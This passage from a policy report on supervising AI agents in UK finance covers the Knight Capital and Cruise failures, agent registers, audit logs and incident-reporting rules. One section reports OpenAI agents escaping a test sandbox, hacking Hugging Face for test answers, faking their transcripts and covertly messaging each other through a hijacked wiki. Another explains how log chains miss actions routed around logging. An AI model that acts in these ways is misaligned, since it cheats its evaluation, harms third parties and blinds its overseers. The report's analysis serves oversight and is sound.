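The case of the American trading firm Knight Capital shows how a regulator assigns blame under a rule about controls when automated software goes wrong. In late July 2012, Knight updated the program that split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, explains what happened next.

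A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once activated it. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that signaled to this function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server started filling orders and did not stop when they were complete.

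Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers fail in the same way.

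The SEC's rule required brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of trading, including ones to block duplicate orders and orders that would exceed a preset financial limit. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but reaching it did not stop any trading. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the update. The SEC thought such a check could have prevented the episode.

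Senior staff had believed that the firm complied. Their review before the rule took effect had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not covered a malfunction in the order program itself. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that fault but did not check whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The chief executive's annual certificate was also defective because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

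Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule, came more than 14 months after the failure. If the rule had simply prohibited duplicate orders, the trading records would have proved a breach the same day, but other brokers would have learned much less from that finding about what to fix.

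The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that investors had to rescue the firm and that it later merged with a competitor. Knight was trading with its own money, so it had a strong reason to prevent the failure even without a rule. A bank whose agent wrongly refuses refunds keeps the customers' money, and it profits from the mistake unless customers or the regulator notice. The penalty therefore has to provide more of the bank's incentive to prevent such mistakes.

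Knight's program was also much simpler than an AI agent. It followed fixed instructions, and investigators could trace the failure to one server. They might never find such a clear cause for an agent's behaviour. But the controls Knight lacked would have worked without anyone knowing the cause. A check on whether far more orders left than came in would have stopped trading even if nobody knew about the old function. A similar check could compare the refund agent's payments with the complaints it had received.

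### When the responsible firm has gone

Unlike Knight, which survived to pay its penalty, many of the companies behind New Zealand's "leaky buildings" did not survive to pay for the damage. In 1991 New Zealand replaced prescriptive building rules with performance requirements and let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve the work. Builders adopted cheaper methods, including smooth exterior panels that let water in and trapped it. Many also used untreated timber frames, which rotted when wet. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) cites reports that as many as 18,000 homes had the problem. A 2009 estimate for the government put the number at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

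Owners often had nobody left to sue. Several large construction companies went into receivership because of the repair costs they expected to face, and some developers had set up a company for one project and closed it afterwards. Insurers stopped covering private certifiers, who needed insurance to operate, and this put many certifiers out of business, including the second-largest firm in Auckland.

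That left the councils. New Zealand law allows a victim to recover the full loss from any party that shares the blame. Suppose repairs cost NZ$300,000 and a court finds the builder 80% responsible and the council 20%. If the builder can pay, the council's share is NZ$60,000. If the builder no longer exists, the council pays the whole NZ$300,000, and local taxpayers bear the cost of the builder's mistakes. In 2011 the government offered to pay a quarter of owners' repair costs, with the council paying another quarter and the owner paying the rest.

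Both official inquiries still supported performance-based building rules. One of them, the Hunn Report, concluded that builders who were free to choose their methods also had to be responsible for the results, and that New Zealand had provided only the freedom. An AI supply chain could develop the same weakness. Suppose a small integrator with £3 million in assets sells a refund agent to 30 lenders, and a faulty update costs each lender's customers £2 million. The integrator can pay only £3 million of the £60 million total, and the rest falls on the lenders, or on customers if the lenders fail too.

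### The deterrence sum

A penalty gives a firm a financial reason to comply only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it is greater than what the firm saves by breaking the rule. If skipping controls on an agent saves £2 million and the regulator has a 5% chance of detecting this, the penalty must exceed £40 million (£2 million divided by 0.05).

A firm with £10 million in assets can lose at most that much, even if the fine is £40 million. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". At a 5% chance of detection, its expected penalty is no more than £500,000, which is less than the £2 million it saves by skipping the controls. Larger fines would not change this, so the regulator must raise the chance of detection above 20% to bring the expected penalty above £2 million. If the regulator detected half of all breaches, a penalty just above £4 million would be enough to deter large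 and small firms alike.

Legal limits on fines can have the same effect as a lack of assets. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a small or medium-sized company that breaches most of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover of €40 million, this is €1.2 million. If skipping the required controls saved the company €2 million, the fine would be too small to deter it even if detection were certain.

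Personal penalties can help. Mills argues that the Senior Managers Regime makes firms less likely to pursue growth at all costs and treat fines as a price worth paying. Suppose the small firm's head of complaints would earn a £50,000 bonus by skipping the controls but would lose £2 million in future earnings if the FCA banned them. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected loss is £100,000, so the manager has a reason to install the controls even though the company does not. But if the FCA could prove a lack of reasonable steps in only one detected case out of three, the expected loss would fall to about £33,000, and the manager would again gain by skipping the controls. When it is hard to show who controlled an agent, the deterrent is therefore weaker, and blame is harder to assign afterwards.

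These sums assume that firms know the risk and decide by calculation alone. Many comply because they think they should, or because they fear a scandal. Others fail without calculating anything. Knight stood to lose far more than any controls would have cost, but it didn't have them because nobody had asked what would happen if the program went wrong. A larger fine can persuade a firm to act on a risk it knows about, but inspection and shared incident reports are more useful for a risk it has overlooked.

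### Insurance, bonds and upstream liability

Compulsory insurance would let customers collect compensation even after the responsible firm had closed. An insurer also has reason to check a firm's controls and charge more if they are poor. The FCA prohibits insurance against its fines, so a bank could insure the compensation it might owe and still fear a fine.

Insurance works best when losses are familiar and don't all happen at once. Suppose 20 banks each have a 1% chance a year of a £50 million claim over their agents. The insurer will pay an average of £10 million a year. If the failures are independent and the insurer has £200 million, it will almost never receive more claims than it can pay. If all 20 banks use the same model and fail together, the average is still £10 million, but each year there is a 1% chance of £1 billion in claims. Insurers may respond by excluding the risk or leaving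 the market, as they did with New Zealand's certifiers. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. If the law requires insurance for agents and nobody sells it, firms can't legally deploy them.

A firm that posts a bond doesn't need to find an insurer. It deposits money before deploying the agent and gets the money back if no valid claims emerge. Since 1977, American law has required coal companies to post bonds for restoring surface mines, but some states let large companies promise to pay instead. Several of the biggest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with such promises outstanding, so a bond should be money that the firm can't spend.

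A bond large enough to deter a small firm may also keep it out of the market, which would benefit larger competitors. The regulator could scale the bond to the size of the deployment. A lender that deposited £1 million might be allowed to run an agent that could cause at most £1 million of harm before the next review, and would deposit more as the agent handled more complaints. The regulator would also have to decide how long to hold the money, because customers may take years to discover that an agent wrongly refused them, just as leaks appeared years after the builders had finished.

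Upstream liability makes suppliers pay for failures they helped to cause. This is useful when a supplier can fix a problem more cheaply than its customers can. Suppose a developer could remove a fault in its model for £1 million, while 50 banks would have to spend £200,000 each, or £10 million in total, to work around it. If only the banks are liable, the developer may not fix the fault unless the banks can agree to demand it.

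Contracts can achieve some of this. The FCA already requires firms that outsource important work to have their suppliers promise, among other things, to disclose problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this led suppliers to offer special terms for financial firms. They expect AI suppliers to resist similar terms for agents, because the main risk is so unpredictable. A small lender will have little power to insist on them, and an integrator's promise has no value if the integrator can't pay.

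Legislation could impose the liability directly, but existing law leaves gaps. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so it would not help a customer whose refund an agent had wrongly denied. If the law extended liability to such losses, developers could fairly object, because they often don't know that a bank has connected their model to a payment system. And if developers paid for everything, banks would have less reason to check the agent's refusals.

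For the refund agent, it would be simplest for customers if the bank compensated them immediately, whoever was at fault, and then recovered a share from its suppliers. In the duplicate payments case, the bank itself lost the money. To recover a share of that loss, it would have to show that the duplicates resulted from the developer's update combined with the integrator's one-minute limit. It could do that only if both companies had to tell it what they had changed and when.

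## What a supervisor must be able to see

The FCA, like the bank tracing its duplicate payments, depends on records that other companies keep. To apply an outcome-based rule or a property-based standard to deployed agents, it needs to know which agents are running, who is responsible for them, what each one did, and with whose permission. It also needs to know when something went wrong or nearly did, and whether anyone outside the firm was harmed.

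### A register of deployed agents

A supervisor can't check an agent it doesn't know about. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes giving agents a registered identity that can be traced to an accountable person or company, much as a company must register an address for receiving legal papers. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, as employers check that a new employee may legally work. Revoking the registration would act as an off-switch, because nobody could lawfully do business with the agent.

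This would work well for an agent that shops for a customer's insurance, since every insurer could turn it away. It would do less to stop the refund agent, which deals mostly with the bank's own systems. For that agent, the register is more useful as a list. An entry could name the bank and the responsible senior manager, the integrator, the model and its version, the tools the agent can use, its payment limits and the date of each change. If the developer then reported a fault in one version, the FCA could find every bank running it the same day. Entries would have to be updated whenever the agents changed, because if the developer updates its model every two months, a register that banks complete once a year will usually be wrong.

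Mills recommends a similar foundation for agents that act for consumers. Each agent would carry a verifiable mandate stating what the agent may do, the limits on its actions, and how the customer can withdraw the mandate. Mills prefers to develop these standards through the FCA's work on Open Finance, which lets customers share their financial data between companies, but acknowledges that agents may spread before the standards are ready.

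### What an agent's log must contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. For example, suppose a customer says that the bank took a £620 loan payment twice and that the agent refunded only £490.

| Condition | The auditor's question | What a complete log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | It found two payments of £620 on the loan account and sent £490 to the customer's current account. |
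| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | It had first requested £620. The payment gateway held that request for a manager, and the agent cancelled it before anyone replied. |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rule? | Refunds above £500 need a manager's approval. The agent paid £490, so it complied. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The head of complaints gave the agent its authority. The log also identifies the integrator's software and the developer's model, with their versions. |
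| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Each entry carries a digital signature and a code that ties it to the entry before. |

This would look like an ordinary £490 refund if the auditor couldn't see the cancelled request. The request shows that the agent reduced the amount after meeting an obstacle, so the auditor can search for other customers who received slightly less than £500.

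A supervisor can't tell from the log whether the bank owed the customer £620. The second payment might have been for an earlier month that she had missed, so somebody has to check the loan agreement. The log also can't show why the agent reduced the amount, because an agent's explanation may be plausible but false. Nian and colleagues limit their method to rules that a machine can check, so it doesn't cover whether the bank treated her fairly.

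A single missing field can prevent an auditor from checking whether a rule was followed. If the log recorded amounts but not approvals, no auditor could use it to tell whether managers had approved the refunds above £500, however many entries it contained.

Nian and colleagues describe three ways to get this evidence. Before launch, engineers can scan an agent's code for actions that it doesn't log. While the agent runs, separate software can check and record each action before it happens. Afterwards, investigators can reconstruct events from whatever records survive. A firm needs all three, because the scan can't show what the agent will do and investigators can't recover information that nobody captured.

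The evidence is strongest for the software that runs alongside the agent. Aegis, the tool tested, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible when a model takes a second or more to respond. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. If the refund agent took ten actions per complaint, that rate would mean 12,000 false alarms a month. Aegis recorded which agent acted, but not the full chain of people and agents that had delegated the task.

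The other two kinds of evidence are weaker. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 44% of them critical. A system that passes unchecked instructions to its tools is unlikely to keep reliable records, but these weaknesses are not themselves gaps in logging. For reconstruction, Nian and colleagues hid statistical signals in each agent's text. They could then match 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent in their main tests, but about 22% to 24% in a harsher test that removed every agent's name. The researchers built all three tools themselves and have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

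### How an untampered log can be incomplete

The code in each log entry is a short string that software calculates from the previous entry. If someone later changes a payment from £490 to £620, the codes after it no longer match. But as Zhao's email example showed, the codes can't reveal an action that was never logged. If the agent has an old connection to the payment system that bypasses the log, it can send refunds through it and the codes will still match.

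Nian and colleagues acknowledge a related problem. Their measure of coverage can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest marking the start and end of each step. This would expose a task that broke off halfway, but not one that bypassed the logging software.

The better test is to compare the log with records from other systems. If the payment ledger shows 41,200 refunds in March and the agent's log shows 41,188, twelve refunds are missing from the log. Refusals don't appear in the ledger, but the bank can check that the log contains an outcome for every complaint in its inbox.

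These records are still weak evidence if the bank controls all of them, because anyone who holds the whole log and the signing key can rewrite the entries and recalculate every code. To address this, the bank could send the latest code to an outside organisation each night. The code is only a few dozen characters long and contains no customer data. Rewriting earlier entries would change the code, so a match with the outside copy would prove that the bank had not altered those entries since sending it, though not that the log was complete at the time.

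An incident in July 2026 showed how little a supervisor may learn from one company's records. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) explains that the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the break-in a week after it happened.

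OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them (Willison, 2026). Some of the agents had also faked their own transcripts, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by LawAI, a legal research institute.

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face detected the attack itself and rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 events. But Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack. It found no bulk extraction of data in the logs it reviewed, which, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, doesn't prove that no data was taken.

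Victims like Hugging Face may know about the harm before the responsible firm does, but not know whom to tell. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts to message each other. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that outside researchers discovered the takeover. A supervisor therefore needs a way for outsiders to report harm and a register to match their reports to a firm. For the refund agent, the outsider might be a shopkeeper whose payment the bank wrongly reversed. But an agent that escapes its developer's controls may not show its registered identity, so the supervisor would also need to compare times and technical traces.

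### What counts as a serious incident

Supervisors can't read every log, so they also rely on firms to report failures. In July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Freshfields notes that the European Commission's draft guidance on the first doesn't address the second, but both rely on the same definition. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

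- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face breach does not fit this definition well. It injured nobody, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. LawAI explains that Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law and that no public information suggests a serious violation of fundamental rights. Read literally, the Act would not have required a report, even though about 700 agents had attacked another company's servers.

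The Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed both fill this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither binds the courts. OpenAI reported the breach, but LawAI says the company did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

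It is also unclear how far the Act covers models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A second model also took part, and because OpenAI released it during the incident, the EU had a stronger claim to a report. Lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to change the Act's exemption for research and testing (MLex, 2026).

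The state laws that Arnold and Llerena examine, in California, New York and Illinois, have a different weakness. They share a definition of a "critical safety incident" with four categories, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer would often have to investigate before it knew whether it had to report, even though the report is meant to prompt an investigation.

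LawAI recommends that California instead list events that a company can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and require a report whether or not anyone suffers harm. It would add near misses to the list, which are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose the bank's payment gateway blocks 40 attempts a month to send money to the wrong account, and tests show that it catches 99% of such attempts. The bank can then estimate that about 0.4 a month get through, or roughly five a year, without waiting for customers to lose money.

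Neither the EU's definition nor the American one would normally cover 3,000 wrongly refused refunds, because lost money isn't physical damage. The FCA's broader rule requires firms to tell the regulator anything it would reasonably expect to know, but leaves the bank to judge what to report. The FCA could add a few specific reporting triggers for agents, such as a payment missing from the log, a failed stop control, or 500 wrong refusals with the same cause.

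### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Road safety regulators already use definite triggers. Since 2021, America's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. A company doesn't have to decide whether its software was to blame, and it must report even if the software switched off just before the impact. But the agency doesn't collect the distance each fleet has driven, so the reports alone wouldn't show that a fleet with 50 crashes in 50 million miles has a lower crash rate than one with five crashes in one million.

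Companies can also leave the most important fact out of their reports. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise staff knew this by the next day, but the company left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

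California's vehicle regulator said Cruise had also shown it a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, but Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by the company later found that poor internet connections had interrupted the video at several meetings with officials, and that staff had not described the dragging aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report.

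The omission mattered because the first impact was largely another driver's fault, while the taxi's own software caused the dragging. If the regulators had received the full recording automatically, they would not have depended on what Cruise staff chose to mention. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes it a crime for the companies behind self-driving vehicles to withhold certain safety information. Both measures would be useful for AI agents, whose failures people seldom witness.

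### The Agentic Supervisory Model

A supervisor can miss a problem that many firms share, even if each firm's reports are complete. Supervisors mostly examine one firm at a time, using documents the firm submits periodically. Mills recommends that the FCA build an "Agentic Supervisory Model", in which the regulator's own AI tools would monitor outcomes across firms in near real time. The tools would combine data such as complaints and prices, look for unusual patterns and prepare questions for firms.

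Suppose 20 banks use the same model for refunds, and an update raises the share of valid claims it gets wrong from 1.5% to 1.9%. Each bank reviews 1,000 valid claims a month, so it sees about 19 mistakes instead of 15. Chance alone would produce a rise that large about one time in four, and every bank is still within its 2% limit. But across all 20 banks, mistakes rise from 300 to 380, which chance alone would produce about once in 1,000 times. If each bank handles 50,000 valid claims a month, the update harms 4,000 more customers every month. With a register of model versions, the FCA could also check whether banks using other models had seen the same rise.

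Other harms come from firms making the same choice. If several lenders use similar models, they may all stop lending to the same group of people, although each lender sees only its own commercial decision. Reed and colleagues warn that agents with similar training may converge on one strategy without agreement between their owners, and that this could move markets faster than human herding. Monitoring can detect this only once it has started. Parliament's Treasury Committee has therefore recommended stress tests designed for AI, which could show, before a real shock, how firms' systems would react together.

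Reed and colleagues also doubt how much regulators can learn from past failures, because an agent that made a mistake once may not repeat it. This is a good reason not to generalize from one strange refusal. It is less persuasive when an agent makes thousands of similar decisions, because the rate of mistakes can be stable even if nobody can predict the next one.

The monitoring would be slower than "near real time" suggests. The FCA could see within minutes that refusals had doubled, but it would not know how many were wrong until people had reviewed a sample. The FCA would also need banks to record complaints the same way. Mills expects small firms to need simpler systems and more time.

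The Mills review would let the FCA's AI recommend actions or prepare them for approval, but not act on its own, even within set limits and with staff observing. For example, the AI could draft a demand for a bank's records, but a supervisor would have to approve it. Requiring approval is sensible, though it can become a formality. If the FCA tracked 20 indicators at 1,000 firms every day and each reading had a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff would receive about 200 false alarms a day. The review recognises that the FCA must decide how large a change in an indicator has to be before it matters.

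Kim and colleagues found that models' mistakes overlap, so the regulator's tools might also miss the same problems the banks miss. The FCA would still need people to examine some of the cases its tools had passed as normal.

### Privacy, cost and the incentive not to look

A log detailed enough to settle a disputed refund contains the customer's messages, account details and perhaps an explanation of why they missed a payment. Data protection law tells firms to keep no more personal data than they need, and Nian and colleagues don't resolve this conflict. The FCA could reduce it by continuously collecting only totals and asking for full records only in the cases it samples. The bank could also store conversations separately and put only a code for each one in the log. It could then delete a conversation without breaking the chain of codes, but nobody could check that case again, and some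 customers may complain only years later, as happened with PPI.

Incident reports need some secrecy too. If customers discover a phrase that makes the refund agent pay invalid claims, the FCA should warn other banks before it publishes anything. According to LawAI, California's law doesn't allow this kind of warning because officials can't share a developer's report with others exposed to the same failure.

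Recording the agent's actions should cost much less than reviewing them. An integrator can build the logging once for all its customers, but every lender still has to pay people to check whether refusals were right, and lenders may prefer not to know. LawAI finds a similar incentive in California's law. Large developers must submit summaries of their assessments of internal risks but can decide how thoroughly to assess them, so a developer that looks less carefully has less to disclose.

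One remedy is to protect firms that report their own mistakes. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. LawAI suggests a similar safe harbour for AI developers. Avoiding a fine may not be enough to persuade a bank to report, because it would still have to compensate its customers.

Suppose a review would reveal that the bank owes customers £300,000. If the bank reports this, it pays the £300,000 and no fine. If it never looks, there is a 10% chance that the FCA will find out, order the same compensation and add a £1 million fine. The expected cost of not looking is therefore £130,000. The fine would have to exceed £2.7 million for looking to be cheaper, even if the review cost nothing. With a 50% chance of discovery, any fine above £300,000 would be enough.

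## Inspectors, auditors and the power to intervene

A regulator's chance of discovering a failure depends on how many inspectors it sends and whether they understand what they see. New Zealand had very few qualified inspectors when an explosion at the Pike River coal mine killed 29 men on 19 November 2010. The mine's staff had reported explosive levels of methane 21 times in the previous 48 days.

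### Pike River

In 1992 New Zealand passed a goal-setting safety law, based on the British model, that required employers to take all practicable steps to protect workers. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012) compared this law with the earlier regime, under which specialist inspectors visited small coal mines every month and large ones every week, sometimes without warning. Mine owners could not start new workings until an inspector had approved the plans.

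After 1992 officials increasingly saw safety as the mine owner's job and thought this allowed them to inspect less. From 1993 to 1998 the mining inspection group had 20 to 25 people, including support staff and specialists in quarries and petroleum. In 1998 the government moved the group into the Department of Labour. Several inspectors resigned, and only two made the move. From 2001 to 2011 the country had one or two mining inspectors at a time, responsible for about 1,000 mines, tunnels and quarries. Underground coal mines received an average of 8.7 inspections in the year to June 1997. By the late 2000s the department planned four a year, each lasting four to eight hours, and told the mine about them in advance.

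The inspectors also lacked training and support. According to the Royal Commission, their managers had no mining expertise, and one inspector's ventilation course covered factories and warehouses. His colleague Michael Firmin said he could ask a mine to show him its ventilation work, but "I need the qualifications to ask, is it adequate?" A goal-setting law depends on someone qualified to judge whether safety measures are adequate, because it contains no list of required equipment to check.

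When inspectors found problems, they preferred to negotiate. They made 2,969 agreements with coal mines between 2005 and mid-2010, but issued only 11 orders to stop work between 2005 and mid-2011, five of them in 2011, after the explosion. An inspector testified that an order stopping production at Pike River would probably have needed approval from "higher above". At a gold mine that had run illegally for years with only one way out, enforcement took about six months after he raised the problem.

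The Royal Commission concluded that the two inspectors could not carry out their legal duties. More inspectors might not have prevented the explosion, since the company had not acted on its own methane readings. The older regime had failures too, including a mine fire that killed four people in 1985. Serious injury rates rose in the 1990s as inspections fell, but better reporting may explain part of the rise.

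### Whether inspections reduce harm

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors tend to visit places that have just had an accident. Injuries usually fall after a bad year anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect. Researchers can avoid this problem with data from California, where the workplace safety regulator randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006.

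Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones the regulator had not picked. The inspected firms later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs, and the improvement seemed to last at least five years. Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress under the same title that the researchers counted insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep better injury records, so a firm's own log can show more injuries after a visit even as the workplace gets safer. A bank's reports of wrong refusals might rise for the same reason after the FCA inspected its refund agent.

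Levine's team found no sign that inspections harmed the businesses, though some estimates are imprecise. The effect on sales could have been anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. The study covered only one regulator and single-site firms, and it could not measure how the threat of a visit affects firms that never receive one.

Levine described the study as a randomised trial, but the researchers did not know which firms had been in the random draw but not selected, so they had to find matching firms themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore classed the study as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate".

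A later federal study fixed that problem. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises its results for 13,251 unusually hazardous workplaces entered in a lottery for inspection. Being selected reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. Chance alone would produce an effect at least that large about 7% of the time. Only about 80% of the selected workplaces were inspected, and each inspection prevented an estimated 0.8 serious injuries. At $3,400 per inspection, preventing one serious injury cost about $4,250. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports a larger reduction of 9% over five years. The first estimate may be low partly because inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that were not selected, within three years of the lottery.

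So inspections probably prevent harm, by a modest amount and at low cost. Inspecting a factory mostly improves that factory, but an inspector who finds a fault in a refund agent that one integrator sold to 50 lenders could get it fixed for all of them. However, a wrongly refused refund is much harder to see than a missing machine guard.

How regulators choose which sites to inspect also matters. America's federal workplace safety regulator is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues calculate that it could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would do the most good. Sending them where it expected the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. The FCA could rank banks by their expected number of wrong refusals,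 but a bank that never reviews its refusals would look safe, so the FCA should pick some of its visits at random.

### Norway's petroleum regulator

Finding a problem is only useful if somebody checks that the firm fixed it. Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019) examined how well the Petroleum Safety Authority did this between 2013 and 2017. The authority supervised oil companies through dialogue and trust, mostly by reviewing their management systems.

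The authority's inspectors repeatedly found that the Italian company Eni had not controlled possible ignition sources on its Goliat platform. The authority let production start in January 2016 on condition that Eni finish the work, but did not check that it had. Equinor, Eni's partner, had reviewed the platform and found that much remained to be done, but the authority never asked for Equinor's report. It ordered Eni to stop production only in autumn 2017, after someone raised concerns about the electrical system.

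At the Mongstad refinery, the authority knew about recurring gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog. In 2016 it reviewed the maintenance system on paper without inspecting the plant, and a serious leak followed later that year. At both sites, companies told the authority in writing that they had fixed problems when they had not. Over the whole period, the authority suspended operations once and never used its power to fine.

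The minister responsible objected that the auditors had picked unusually difficult cases. That is a fair reason not to assume that every Norwegian platform was like Goliat, and the country had not had a major offshore accident since 1985. But the Office of the Auditor General replied that the authority had followed these sites more closely than most, and also found that it handled reported incidents well. In the Petroleum Safety Authority's *Report from the Auditor General*, director Anne Myhrvold accepted that the authority might have been too slow to use its powers in certain cases.

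The ministry judged the regulator's effectiveness largely by what companies said about it at annual meetings, so it had little chance of learning that those companies were ignoring the regulator's findings.

A regulator could make the same mistake with the refund agent by taking the bank's word. Suppose the FCA finds that the agent misreads complaints about joint accounts, and the bank replies that it has corrected the instructions. The FCA could check by resubmitting the 50 complaints the agent got wrong, along with 200 new ones of the same kind in case the bank had fixed only the examples it was shown. That might take an afternoon, whereas checking Goliat meant sending engineers to a platform in the Barents Sea.

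### From advice to a stop order

For the refund agent, the "responsive" enforcement that Black recommends might look like this, from the mildest step to the most severe.

| Step | What the FCA does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Tells the bank that it reviews too few refusals | Nobody has lost money, and the bank is willing |
| Agreed plan | Accepts the bank's promise to fix joint-account errors by a set date, then tests again | The harm is small and easy to repay |
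| Formal notice | Orders the fix by a deadline | The bank missed the agreed date |
| Restriction | Lets the agent pay refunds but not refuse them | Customers are losing money now |
| Stop order | Switches the agent off until the FCA is satisfied | The agent is sending money to the wrong people, or nobody can tell what it is doing |

The gentler steps work because the firm knows harsher ones may follow. New Zealand's mine owners had little reason to expect harsher steps, because there had been almost 3,000 agreements and only 11 stop orders.

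With AI agents, regulators also have less time to work through the steps one by one. If the refund agent wrongly refuses 5% of 50,000 valid claims a month, another 15,000 customers would be wrongly refused during six months of negotiation. The FCA should restrict the agent as soon as it has good evidence of continuing losses and discuss the permanent fix afterwards. Inspectors who need approval before acting may wait too long or not ask, so the FCA could let the supervisor on duty impose a three-day restriction, which a senior colleague would review before it expired.

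### Stopping an agent that other services need

Switching off the refund agent would protect customers from its mistakes but leave about 3,300 people a day with nobody to answer their complaints. At ten minutes per complaint, the bank would need about 100 full-time staff to take over. If it had dismissed those staff when it bought the agent, the FCA might leave a bad agent running because shutting it down would also harm customers.

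Other software may also depend on the agent. The bank's debt-collection system, for example, might pause collection while a complaint is open. If the refund agent stops, collection stays paused. If the system treats a lack of updates as a sign that the complaint is closed, it starts collecting from people who may owe nothing. Some customers will have received a message promising a refund that the agent had not yet paid. If 20 banks use the same model, an order against the model would leave 2 million complaints a month without an agent.

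A narrower order often does less damage. Taking away only the agent's power to refuse would send roughly half the complaints to staff and let the rest go through. Restoring the previous version might be enough if an update caused the fault, although Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses by removing new code in a hurry. The bank should rehearse both moves in advance.

The property-based standard should therefore require more than a stop control. The bank should also show, perhaps once a year, that it can run for a week without the agent. To do this, it would need some trained staff or a second agent on a different model, a list of every system that relies on the first agent, and a record of unfinished tasks. These measures would reduce what the bank saves by using an agent.

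American politicians have concentrated on the kill switch itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Congress had no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill or two other AI bills.

### How independent an auditor is

Regulators with too few inspectors often ask firms to hire outside auditors. Professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not, mainly according to who pays it and whom it works for. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that this distinction is too crude for AI agents, especially when the auditor uses an agent too, and instead grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales.

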